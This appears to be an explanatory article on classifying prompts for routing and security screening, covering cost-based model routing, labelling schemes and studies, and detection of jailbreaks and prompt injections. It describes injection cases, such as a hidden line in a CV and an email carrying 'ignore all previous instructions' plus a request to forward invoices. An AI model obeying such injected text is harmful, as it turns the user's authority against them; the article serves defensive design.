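# Classifying incoming prompts by type, wording, channel and security signals

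## What a prompt classifier decides and what it can see

A prompt classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a text before a large language model acts on it. (A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text one token at a time; a token is a word or word fragment.) The label may be as simple as "programming question" or "possible attack". The application around the model can use the label or score for routing, which means choosing which model or procedure handles the text, or for screening, which means deciding whether to allow, restrict or block the text.

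Spam filters do a similar job for email, and much of the same statistics applies. Mistakes can do more harm with a language model, though. A person can ignore spam that reaches the inbox, whereas a language model may follow the instructions in the message.

### What reaches the model

In the technical sense, a prompt is any text or other input that reaches the model, whether the user typed it or the application fetched it. The everyday sense is narrower and covers only what a person types into a chat window.

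The US standards institute, NIST (2025), illustrates this with a financial assistant. The developer first gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, to be a helpful financial assistant and to be concise. A user then asks about a company's net income, the model answers, and the user asks a follow-up question about cash flow. For the follow-up, the application searches a store of documents and adds the company's earnings announcements, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent, a system that lets the model use tools such as a search engine or a mail client, also adds the result of each tool call. The application joins these pieces into one sequence, called the context, and the model uses it to write its reply.

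Joining data and instructions in one prompt creates a security problem, and NIST traces many of these applications' weaknesses to it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A developer can set up a database query so that the engine never interprets a user's input as a command, whatever the input contains. Language models offer no equivalent, because they only predict the next token. Developers can mark which passages are data and train models to prioritize the real instructions, but David C argues that the underlying technology still makes no distinction between the two.

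A classifier can have better information about where each text came from than the model it protects. The application fetches each text, so it can record the source and pass that record to a classifier that runs before the texts are combined. A classifier that receives only the combined context has to infer each source from markings and appearance, and an attacker has some control over appearance.

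### Routing and screening

The purpose of routing is mostly to save money. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) describes the premise as sending each query to the cheapest model that can answer it correctly. *RouteJudge* (2026) adds delay and the task's particular requirements to the trade-off.

A router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists its criteria as the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a user's request to think hard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that four months after the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and Go subscribers to the reasoning model and gave them the fast model by default.

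A router can err by sending a hard query to a model that fails it (under-routing) or an easy one to a model that succeeds at needless expense (over-routing). Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that these errors are not equally serious. Over-routing wastes money, in an amount the operator can see on the bill, and some of the user's time. The Decoder noted in its account of OpenAI's withdrawal that reasoning models often take several minutes, and most users do not want to wait. The harm from a bad answer depends on how someone uses it, and averages can hide that harm. In a hypothetical example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model answers 99% of all requests correctly, but the other 1% are all one type of question about medication interactions, which it gets wrong every time.

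Screening and routing use the same text to make different decisions. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) refers to screening as admission, which means deciding whether a request may enter the system at all. The system makes this decision when the request arrives, before any other processing. Routing then selects the policy for handling the requests that were admitted. The paper adds that a system without an explicit admission decision has in effect decided to admit everything.

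The two errors also have different consequences. When a classifier wrongly blocks a prompt, a person with a legitimate question gets a refusal. If the question was blocked because it merely resembled an attack, the error is called over-blocking, or "over-defense" in many papers. A missed attack reaches the model, and the damage depends on what the model can do. David C advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. An assistant that can only summarise email may produce a misleading summary, while one that can also send email may send confidential documents outside the company.

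A system can respond to a risky prompt without blocking it. *HiRoute* (2026) estimates the probability that an input is safe. If the estimate is high enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the system first adds safety prompts to the context, composed to fit the risks it has estimated. The screening judgement therefore determines how the input is routed. Many practical systems need something similar, because a doubtful message often calls for caution rather than refusal.

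An application that fetches documents needs to check those documents as well as the user's message. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* place one filter on requests before the model and another on responses after it, and add a document scan for applications with retrieval. The response filter is not a prompt classifier, because it checks the model's output. It also cannot replace one, because by the time it runs, the model has already read the attack and an agent may have acted on it.

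### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Screening for security looks mainly for jailbreaks and prompt injections, two terms that people often mix up.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user gives a model to try to make it break its own safety rules, for instance by producing content it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions an application gave its model. NIST defines it by its mechanism, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct when the user supplies it and indirect when it arrives in content the application gives the model to read, such as a web page, document or email.

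David C's example of indirect prompt injection is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* says that each technique can aid the other but that the two are distinct. For somebody building a classifier, the useful difference is that the suspect is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in an indirect injection. In an indirect injection, the user is usually innocent and may well be the victim, so blocking the user's request punishes the wrong person.

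OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded so far. The ranking is therefore better read as practitioners' judgement of the danger than as a measure of past damage.

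### Three messages to an email assistant

Consider an assistant that can search a user's mailbox, summarise what it finds and send mail on the user's behalf. Three texts reach it.

| Message | Content | How it arrives | Right screening label | Right handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A request for a summary of this week's invoices | The user types it | Harmless | Search the mailbox and summarise |
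| B | A security trainer's question: why is the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" risky? | The user types it | Harmless | Answer the question; no mailbox access needed |
| C | The phrase "ignore all previous instructions", and a request to forward the invoices | It sits in an email in the mailbox | Indirect prompt injection | Do not forward anything; keep the email from steering the assistant |

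A and C can occur in the same task. When the user sends A, the assistant opens the week's mail, which includes C. A classifier that checks only what the user types will correctly pass A but never check C. To catch C, the application has to run the classifier again on each email it fetches.

The right response to C also leaves A intact. The application can withhold the one email and summarise the rest, or it can let the model read the email without letting it send anything. For the second option, David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger is not allowed to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be allowed to either.

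### Four families of evidence

A program assigns these labels based on features, which are measurable properties of a prompt or its circumstances. These features fall into four groups.

A prompt's type is the task it sets, along with that task's subject and difficulty. In Message A, the task is to summarise the user's own mail. Systems use these features mainly for routing. For example, one design in *SCX Router* (2026) predicts a request's task, difficulty and domain, then checks records of how well each available model performs on such work.

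Wording is how the text is phrased. Message C contains a command to disregard earlier instructions, and a program can look for that phrase or for other sentences with the same meaning.

The channel is the path the text took to reach the model. B came from the user's keyboard and C came from an email. The application can record the source of each without reading the text.

Security signals are traces of concealment or manipulation in the text or around it. For example, an email may contain text that the model receives but a human reader would not see on the screen. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* stresses that such text can still carry an injection, as long as the model parses it. Hidden text does not prove an attack, but it is rarely needed in an ordinary request for an invoice.

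Messages B and C share the suspicious phrase, so a filter based on wording that blocks every text containing it stops the trainer as well as the attacker. The attacker can also get past the filter by choosing other words, and David C warns against such lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Blocking harmless messages like the trainer's is a known problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reviews work on detectors that label harmless prompts malicious because they contain words such as "ignore" or "system".

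A better classifier reads the whole sentence and can separate B from C by wording alone, because B is a question about the phrase while C uses it. The other half of C, the request to forward the invoices, is an ordinary errand if the user types it. If it arrives in somebody else's email and the assistant follows it, an outsider has used the user's authority. The words can be identical in both cases, so a classifier that has access only to wording can't tell them apart. Akinrele and Gowda describe a matching weakness in language models, which may treat a text as authoritative because of its linguistic form rather than its source.

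The channel alone is not enough to classify a prompt either. Many emails contain requests, nearly all of them legitimate and addressed to the human reader, and a security newsletter might quote the phrase from B to explain it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most screening classifiers turn their features into a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious text. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Some systems reverse the scale. *HiRoute*, for example, scores safety, so a high score lets the input through, but the operator faces the same trade-off.

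A classifier's recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. A filter that only searched for the phrase would flag B and C, so its recall would be 100% (one attack out of one) and its false-positive rate would be 50% (one harmless message out of two).

The two rates have different denominators, and neither gives the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, which also depends on how rare attacks are. Harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, and Akinrele and Gowda warn that even a modest false-positive rate can then make a safeguard unusable. They therefore judge detectors by how many attacks each catches while its false-positive rate stays under a strict limit.

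## Sorting prompts by task, subject and difficulty

"Prompt type" can mean at least five things. Form is whether the text is a question, a command, a template whose blanks the application fills in, or one turn of a conversation. The task is the work the prompt asks for, such as summarising or translating, and the subject is what the text is about. Difficulty is harder to define, because a prompt that one model fails on may be easy for another. For routing, the most useful definition is the chance that a particular model will answer badly. The fifth meaning is whether the prompt needs tools, so that the model has to search, run code or open a file before it can answer.

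Four invented requests to the email assistant show how these properties combine.

| Prompt | Form | Task | Subject | Difficulty | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this week's invoices." | Command | Summarise | Accounts | Low | Mailbox search |
| "Why is the phrase 'ignore all previous instructions' risky?" | Question | Explain | Computer security | Low | None |
| "Is the following message a complaint, an order or neither?", followed by a customer's email | Template | Classify | Customer service | Low | None |
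| "And would the same exemption apply if we had invoiced from Ireland?" | Turn in a conversation | Advise | Tax law | High | Perhaps a document search |

Form is the easiest property to detect but, on its own, probably the least useful. "Could you summarise the invoices?" is phrased as a question but calls for the same work as the command in the first row. The sentence in the last row doesn't specify which exemption the user means, so a classifier may need some of the earlier conversation to get even the subject right.

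### What published schemes label

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages by what the user wants back, a scheme that several later studies have reused. It calls a message Asking if the user seeks information or clarification to inform a decision, Doing if the user wants some output or a task performed, and Expressing if the user shares views or feelings and wants neither. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and had a language model label one message from each. They estimate that 49% of messages are Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work-related messages, about 56% are Doing, and nearly three-quarters of those are writing tasks.

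The same team also sorts messages by topic, and three broad topics account for nearly 80% of use: Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing. These labels mix subject with task, since writing is a task. Practical Guidance differs from Seeking Information in that the answer should vary from user to user. Asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while asking for a workout plan suited to one's own fitness is seeking practical guidance. The workout plan is also hard to classify under the other scheme, because it is both advice and a document that the user wants written.

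Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, argues that real conversations do not fit three categories and proposes four modes instead: assistant, advisor, companion and teacher. These would separate a request for help with integrals from a request to decide between two options, both of which now count as Asking. That distinction might well be useful to a tutoring company, but it might not matter for a router that only chooses between a cheap and an expensive model.

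Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPTPRISM*, take the prompt apart instead of giving the whole of it one label. They define a prompt as an ordered sequence of pairs, each made up of a role and some content, and describe it at three levels:

- The structural level records the role attached to each passage: system, user, assistant or tools.
- The semantic level records what a passage is for. It may be an instruction, reference material, a constraint on the output, a tool's specification or the user's request. There is also a category for adversarial text.
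- The syntactic level records where each component starts and ends, what separates it from the next (a blank line, for example) and which markers it carries, such as bullet points or a closing colon.

The team at Amazon used the scheme to profile collections of prompts, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to annotate them. In a collection built around calls to software functions, instructions made up 34% of the components and tool specifications 33%. In a collection of longer conversations, the largest groups were conversation history (39%) and user requests (34%). A scheme like this helps a router most in identifying prompts that need tools, since the prompt includes the tool specifications. It helps much less in judging difficulty, because a short question with no constraints or reference material can still be very hard.

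*Prompt Assessment for Human-AI Interaction* (Páez Velázquez, Bobrowicz-Campos and Arriaga, 2025) describes a scheme from ISCTE, a university in Lisbon, that sorts prompts by type and complexity. Complexity here is different from difficulty for a model. The researchers wanted prompts of similar complexity for psychology experiments, and first asked two versions of ChatGPT to propose categories. One version proposed 10 categories and 7 levels of complexity, and the other proposed 13 categories and 3 levels. Many of the categories differed only in the verb, such as "explain", "compare" or "analyse". The researchers merged them into task-oriented prompts, which ask for analysis, explanation or help with a task, and reflexive prompts, which ask for advice or personal guidance. They added "both" and "none" as controls and kept three levels of complexity.

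An application with a narrow purpose can use narrower labels. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of students who used ChatGPT on a reading and writing exercise, sorts their prompts into explaining concepts, summarising readings, drafting, proofreading, editing and other. A general scheme would put both drafting and proofreading under Doing, although a teacher would see them very differently.

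### How far people agree on the labels

Páez Velázquez and colleagues tested their scheme by asking 28 adults with no special training to sort 34 prompts into the four categories. On average, 62% of the raters agreed with the researchers on a task-oriented prompt and 52% on a reflexive one, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for requests for a weekly meal plan and for a holiday itinerary, at 82% each. It was much lower for the control categories, at 31% for "both" and 16% for "none", and the raters put most of the "none" prompts under reflexive. Only 12 of the 34 prompts reached 60% agreement in one of the two main categories. The sample is small, but the results suggest that categories that sound sensible may not be obvious to users.

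PromptPrism reports far better figures, with average scores between 0.92 and 1.0, but Jeoung and colleagues set an easier test. Two people scored annotations that Claude had already made, judging whether the tags were well formed, were correct and covered all the relevant text. People may approve a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. The correlation between the two checkers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 and was lowest for coverage in the collection of longer conversations. Jeoung and colleagues describe the check as a pilot.

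Agreement on the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing is less certain. Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers against a set of public conversations. According to Thoughtful Technologist, the set contained 149 conversations and the annotators often disagreed.

People can disagree even about a yes-or-no label. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to find every prompt about digital security or privacy in a large archive. Two security and privacy researchers on the team independently labelled 1,325 prompts and at first agreed on 83% of them. That is low for this task. The paper describes the sample as random, and the final classifier selected fewer than 1% of the archive's prompts, so two people who answered "no" to almost every prompt would have agreed on nearly all of them. The two researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion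 and wrote down their criteria. A prompt qualified if it mentioned a security or privacy concern, needed knowledge of the field or clearly belonged to one of nine categories. Vague texts, general technical questions and role-play did not qualify.

### Labelling 1.7 million prompts

Kim and colleagues then had to apply these criteria to WildChat, a public archive of 3.2 million conversations between real users and language models, which was too much for two people to read. They removed conversations marked as toxic or not in English, split the rest into single prompts and dropped the duplicates. This left 2.3 million prompts, some as long as 700,000 characters. They read the 200 longest and another 500 at random. The long ones were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks with pasted material, and they found no security or privacy question longer than 7,000 characters.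 They removed all prompts above that length and those that opened with known jailbreak phrases, leaving 1.7 million.

Two or three language models voted on each remaining prompt. Qwen 3 and Calme 3.2, which the team could run itself, voted first. The team saved money by calling GPT-5.2 only to break ties, since a third vote could not change the majority when the first two agreed. The vote selected 14,727 prompts.

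To measure accuracy, the two researchers labelled another 500 prompts by hand, of which 74 concerned security or privacy. The classifier found 86% of those 74 (a recall of 0.86), and 98% of the prompts it selected were about security or privacy (a precision of 0.98).

Precision measured on an enriched sample does not carry over to ordinary traffic, whatever the classifier. Relevant prompts are so rare in WildChat that the researchers used keywords to find enough of them for the test, where they made up 74 of the 500 prompts (15%). The published rates imply that the classifier found about 64 of the 74 and wrongly selected about one of the other 426. At that error rate, it would wrongly select about 4,000 prompts across the whole archive, and precision would drop to roughly 73%. The real figure is probably higher, because the keywords will have picked out negatives that resemble security questions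 and are harder than average to classify, but a rate based on a single error is very uncertain.

The authors also checked 500 rejected prompts on which Qwen and Calme had disagreed, because they expected most of the misses to be there. They found 48 (9.6%) that belonged in the set. All 48 resembled prompts that the classifier had already found, so the authors concluded that it was unlikely to be missing a distinct kind of question.

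In a separate step, the team sorted the selected prompts into the nine categories, which range from account management and network security to social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information) and online harassment. A prompt can belong to several categories, and the average is about 1.4. The team compared six models on 300 prompts that two researchers had labelled together. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached an average precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89. The team had also used those prompts to refine the model's instructions, so these figures are likely somewhat optimistic.

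When a study uses a language model to label prompts, the model may follow instructions in the text instead of labelling it. The labelling instructions reprinted in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) therefore tell the model not to perform any instruction or run any code in the transcript. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because the model is still open to prompt injection.

Another problem is how much of the conversation to include. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, studies donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It labels each message using the previous five turns as context, then assigns the whole conversation whichever of Asking, Doing and Expressing is most common. That is reasonable for describing how people use a product, but a router has to act on the current message, and a user who asks four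 questions and then wants a letter written has moved from Asking to Doing. Context may matter less for some subjects. When Kim and colleagues checked 171 security and privacy prompts from 100 conversations, only 10 depended on the surrounding messages.

Labeling long conversations can also take a lot of compute. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a two-step method in which GPT-4o summarizes a conversation in one sentence and the smaller GPT-4o-mini then assigns that sentence to one of 15 topics. The second model processes much less text, but it cannot recover anything the summary left out.

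A subject label from any of these methods is not enough to screen a prompt for harmful intent. Kim and colleagues found people asking how to block an app's internet access and whether a shopping site was safe, but also people seeking help with attacks. One user may ask a model to polish a phishing email for a scam, while another may ask it to draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time. Both requests are writing tasks about phishing.

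### Choosing a model by quality and cost

For routing, labels are useful only if they help to predict how well each model will do. A simple rule then combines the prediction with the price. For each available model *m*, the router computes

score(*m*) = *q*(*m*) − λ × *c*(*m*)

and picks the model with the highest score. Here *q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer to this prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* is the cost of the answer in cents. The operator sets λ (lambda), which is the amount of quality, in points on that scale, that one cent is worth. With λ = 0.2, the router will spend an extra cent only if it expects the answer to improve by more than 0.2.

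The numbers in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Model | Predicted quality | Cost (cents) | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.80 | 0.1 | **0.78** |
| Easy | Large | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Hard | Large | 0.85 | 1.0 | **0.65** |

The large model gives the better answer to both prompts, but the router uses it only for the hard one. The large model costs 0.9 cents more, so its answer has to be better by at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to justify the price. It is better by 0.10 on the easy prompt and by 0.45 on the hard one.

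In the same example, the router sends the two prompts to different models only when λ is between about 0.11 and 0.5. Below that range, the operator puts so little weight on cost that both prompts go to the large model. Above it, both go to the small one. OpenAI's decision to give free users the fast model by default resembles setting a higher λ for them, and a user who asks ChatGPT to think hard is in effect asking for a lower one.

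Quality predictions will often be wrong, and some errors matter more than others. On the easy prompt, the router will wrongly choose the large model if it underestimates the small one by more than 0.08. This could easily happen, but the loss is only 0.08 in score. On the hard prompt, the router would have to overestimate the small model by more than 0.27 to make the wrong choice, and would then lose 0.27. Mistakes in close decisions therefore do little harm, as measured by this score. But if *q* is the share of answers that are correct, it doesn't measure how harmful the wrong answers are, as the 99% average didn't in the medication example, and the operator has to allow for that separately.

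The router can estimate *q* from each model's record on similar prompts, as in the SCX Router design. OpenAI's criteria for the GPT-5 router also combine several of the properties in the first table. Human ratings of complexity may be a poor substitute for a model's record. Raters in the study by Páez Velázquez and colleagues gave a question about a long-standing family conflict 5.25 out of 7 for complexity and a weekly meal plan 3.07. They were judging how hard the prompts would be to answer, but a small model might write acceptable family advice and get the meal plan's shopping list wrong. Only comparing the models' answers can show which prompt needs the larger model.

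### Queries that belong to no category

The rule always picks a model, even when none of them should answer the prompt. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about law, finance and health, with a specialised model for each. Some users will eventually ask about football, write in Danish or send abuse. A classifier with only three labels will still assign the football question to one of those subjects.

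Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark for this situation. The router must assign each query to one of the three subjects or reject it if it belongs to none. It is trained on about 9,600 examples for each subject and no examples of queries it should reject, because an operator cannot collect examples of everything that might arrive. The test contains 9,000 queries within the three subjects and about 13,500 outside them, which the paper calls out-of-distribution. The outside queries come from seven datasets. Three contain toxic, offensive or hateful English, two contain offensive or hateful text in Danish and Slovak, and two contain ordinary questions, one on general facts and one on machine learning.

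The main score is the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), of two accuracies. The first, *a*, is the share of in-scope queries that the router sends to the right subject. The second, *b*, is the share of outside queries that it rejects, averaged over the seven datasets. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice because it stays low if either accuracy is low. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, rejected 99.8% of the outside queries but routed only 26.4% of the in-scope ones correctly. Its harmonic mean is 42%, whereas its ordinary average would be 63%.

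The researchers compared language models, which receive an instruction to choose a subject or reject the query, with several cheaper kinds of classifier. These are the most informative results:

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Outside queries rejected | Combined score | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6% | 667 ms |
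| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 3.6 ms |
| Embeddings with a support vector machine | 99.4% | 71.2% | 82.9% | 1.5 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1% | 0.09 ms |
| Semantic Router library | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7% | 35 ms |
| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% | 33.0% | 8.8 ms |

WideMLP is a small neural network that ignores word order. It gives more weight to the rarer words in a query and passes the result through a single hidden layer. fastText is simpler still and uses one small classifier per subject, built on ready-made word embeddings. The support vector machine draws a boundary around each subject using an embedding of the whole query. The Semantic Router library, from Aurelio Labs, compares the query's embedding with those of a few example sentences for each subject. ModernBERT is a larger network that processes each word in context, and the researchers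 trained it further on the three subjects.

The researchers changed how WideMLP produces probabilities so that it could reject a query. A standard classifier makes the probabilities of all its labels add up to 1, so one of the three subjects can look likely even when none fits. The modified version estimates the probability of each subject separately and rejects the query if no estimate reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 increased the share of queries outside the three subjects that it rejected from 73% to 91%, but reduced accuracy on in-scope queries from 94% to 84%. The headline result uses the best of the three published thresholds. An operator with no examples of outside queries would have to choose a threshold without knowing which is best.

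ModernBERT classified nearly every in-scope query correctly but accepted four out of five out-of-scope queries, even with a threshold of 0.99. High accuracy on familiar subjects is evidently a very poor guide to how a classifier handles unfamiliar ones. The subjects in this test may also be easier to tell apart than they would be in practice. The legal, financial and medical queries each come from a single dataset, so a classifier can do well partly by learning the style of each source.

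The comparison between WideMLP and the language models depends heavily on one small dataset of 128 machine-learning questions. Llama 3.1 8B rejected only 46% of them, while WideMLP rejected 94%. The benchmark gives each of its seven datasets equal weight. Without this one, Llama's average rises to 95% and WideMLP's stays at 91%. Llama's weakness could still matter to an operator, since a specialised assistant can expect to receive polite questions on the wrong subject.

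Products designed for safety screening did poorly as scope filters. Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 93% of the queries in the main hate-speech dataset but none of the machine-learning questions. Those questions were safe, but the benchmark tested whether queries belonged to law, finance or health. Results for Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a framework that puts a language model in front of the main one, varied widely with the model used. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected 88% of outside queries but accepted only 73% of legitimate ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rejected just 21% of outside queries, although the same model rejected 88% when prompted to route queries without the framework.

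Šléher and colleagues conclude that developers should not use a language model for routing by default. WideMLP reached about 96% of the best combined score in roughly a seventeenth of the time Llama needed on the same machine. GPT-4o-mini's time of 667 milliseconds includes a call over the internet, so it is a poor measure of the model's own speed. The small classifiers are most useful when traffic is heavy and the subjects are stable. For a service that handles a few hundred questions a day, Llama's 63 milliseconds is a short wait before an answer that may take several seconds. WideMLP's lower in-scope accuracy also means about 11 more legitimate questions in every hundred go to the wrong model or get rejected.

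## How wording signals intent

A classifier can always use a prompt's wording as evidence, even when the application doesn't record where the text came from. Programs can measure wording in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and how much of the meaning they capture.

### From counting words to comparing meanings

The cheapest method counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to the rare ones. Its standard form is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

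weight(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × log(*N* / df(*t*))

Here tf is the number of times the term *t* occurs in the prompt *d*, *N* is the number of prompts in the training collection, and df is the number of those prompts that contain *t*. Suppose a collection has 1,000 prompts, of which 990 contain "the" and 10 contain "ignore". With natural logarithms, each occurrence of "ignore" has a weight of ln(1,000/10) = 4.6, while each occurrence of "the" has a weight of ln(1,000/990) = 0.01. Software packages make small corrections to this formula. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns from labelled examples how strongly each term indicates an attack.

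Word counts don't capture word order, so "Forward the invoices and ignore the reminder" has the same counts as "Ignore the invoices and forward the reminder". Many systems also count pairs of neighbouring words, but that barely helps here, because the two sentences differ in only one pair ("and ignore" against "and forward").

Grammatical measurements take more computation because a program first has to analyse each sentence. A part-of-speech tagger labels every word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, and each label's share of the text becomes a feature. A dependency parser also links each word to the word it depends on. In "Ignore all previous instructions", the main verb is "ignore", its direct object is "instructions", and "all" and "previous" both depend on "instructions". The sentence has no subject, as English commands usually don't.

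An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. "Summarise this week's invoices" and "Give me a short overview of the latest bills" have no words in common, so TF-IDF treats them as unrelated, but a good embedding puts them near each other. However, no single number in an embedding has an obvious meaning, so an operator can't easily tell why a classifier flagged a text.

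### What grammar can tell a classifier

In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these measurements on the same texts. They catalogued 129 public datasets and analysed seven in detail. They first tested how well each set of features distinguished prompts from ordinary writing. For each set, they trained a small neural network on 3,000 prompts from the seven datasets and 3,000 passages from blogs, Reddit and Wikipedia. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the texts, testing on the rest, and rotating until every text has been tested.

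| Features | Numbers per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 18 | 0.789 |
| Dependencies | 45 | 0.794 |
| Parts of speech and dependencies | 63 | 0.822 |
| TF-IDF | 5,000 | 0.849 |
| Embedding | 384 | 0.899 |
| All of the above | 5,447 | 0.902 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that the 63 grammatical features reach more than 91% of the embedding's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and took 3.0 milliseconds per text to compute on an ordinary processor, while the embedding took 5.7 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

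The 91% figure makes the grammatical features look better than they are. Half the texts in this test were prompts, so a program that labelled everything a prompt would score an F1 of 0.667. The grammatical classifier made about 18 mistakes per 100 texts, and the embedding classifier made 10. Saving 2.7 milliseconds matters little to most services, although doing without a graphics processor may be worth more. GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.919 on a similar but separate sample, or 0.943 with four worked examples in its instructions. It took about 1.6 seconds per text, including network time.

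Telling prompts from prose may be of little use to a router, which receives only prompts, but it could help in checking fetched documents, where a passage that reads like a prompt may be out of place. Zhang and colleagues did not test this use, and ordinary email might be mistaken for prompts because it is full of requests. Among grammatical features, their classifier was most sensitive to subjects, white space and a few others, such as pronouns. White space is informative because prompts contain more numbered steps, code and bullet lists than prose does. These features indicate that someone is writing to a machine, but they don't show whether that person is an honest user or an attacker.

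The second test sorted prompts into five subjects: business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing. Each subject had 1,200 prompts from a single dataset. With cross-validation, the 63 grammatical features reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 and the embedding reached 0.97. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with every label counting equally.) Zhang and colleagues then trained on one dataset per subject and tested on a different one:

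| Features | Both datasets mixed in training and testing | Tested on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Eight formatting features | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 55 grammatical and formatting features | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 47 of these, without formatting | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Embedding | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Removing the formatting features made the classifier worse on familiar datasets but better on new ones, evidently because formatting had helped it recognise the dataset as well as the subject. Results also varied widely by subject. A classifier using the 47 structural features found 99.5% of the coding prompts in the new datasets but only 19% of the business prompts, while one using the embedding found 94% of the business prompts. Both did badly on creative writing (24% and 20%), because one dataset consists of story premises from Reddit and the other of more general writing instructions. GPT-4o-mini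 scored about 0.92 on a similar sample, so it must have handled creative writing much better.

People find a prompt's purpose harder to label than its subject. Two of the authors independently labelled all 129 datasets on six properties and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It corrects for chance agreement, which inflated the 83% figure for security and privacy prompts because nearly every answer was "no". Kappa was 0.857 for subject and between 0.81 and 0.87 for four other properties. It was only 0.606 for cognitive intent, the kind of mental work the prompts call for, such as reasoning or retrieval. Most of the disagreements about cognitive intent concerned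 broad libraries whose prompts serve several purposes.

This kappa measures agreement about whole datasets, so it doesn't show how well people would agree on a single prompt, and "intent" here means purpose, not hostility. Still, the two researchers disagreed about purpose more than about anything else they scored, even though they had documentation and sample prompts, and a classifier usually has much less information than that.

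Wording can also help predict how well a model will answer. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 prompts that ask a model to sort software requirements into functional ones (what the software should do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it should be). A language model paraphrased the definitions in these prompts to produce 9,000 variants. The researchers computed 124 linguistic features for the prompts and ran the variants on five open models. The features predicted 38% to 42% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure. The most consistent predictors included compound nouns, conjunctions, and word and sentence length.

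Varied vocabulary made no useful difference in that study. Zhang and colleagues at first found a correlation of 0.257 between varied vocabulary and answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, but it fell to 0.024 after they controlled for prompt length. Longer prompts repeat more words and tended to get lower-rated answers.

The result from Motger and colleagues is probably more useful for writing prompt templates than for routing, because they compared phrasings of one task, whereas a router has to compare different tasks from different users.

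### Five patterns that suggest hostile intent

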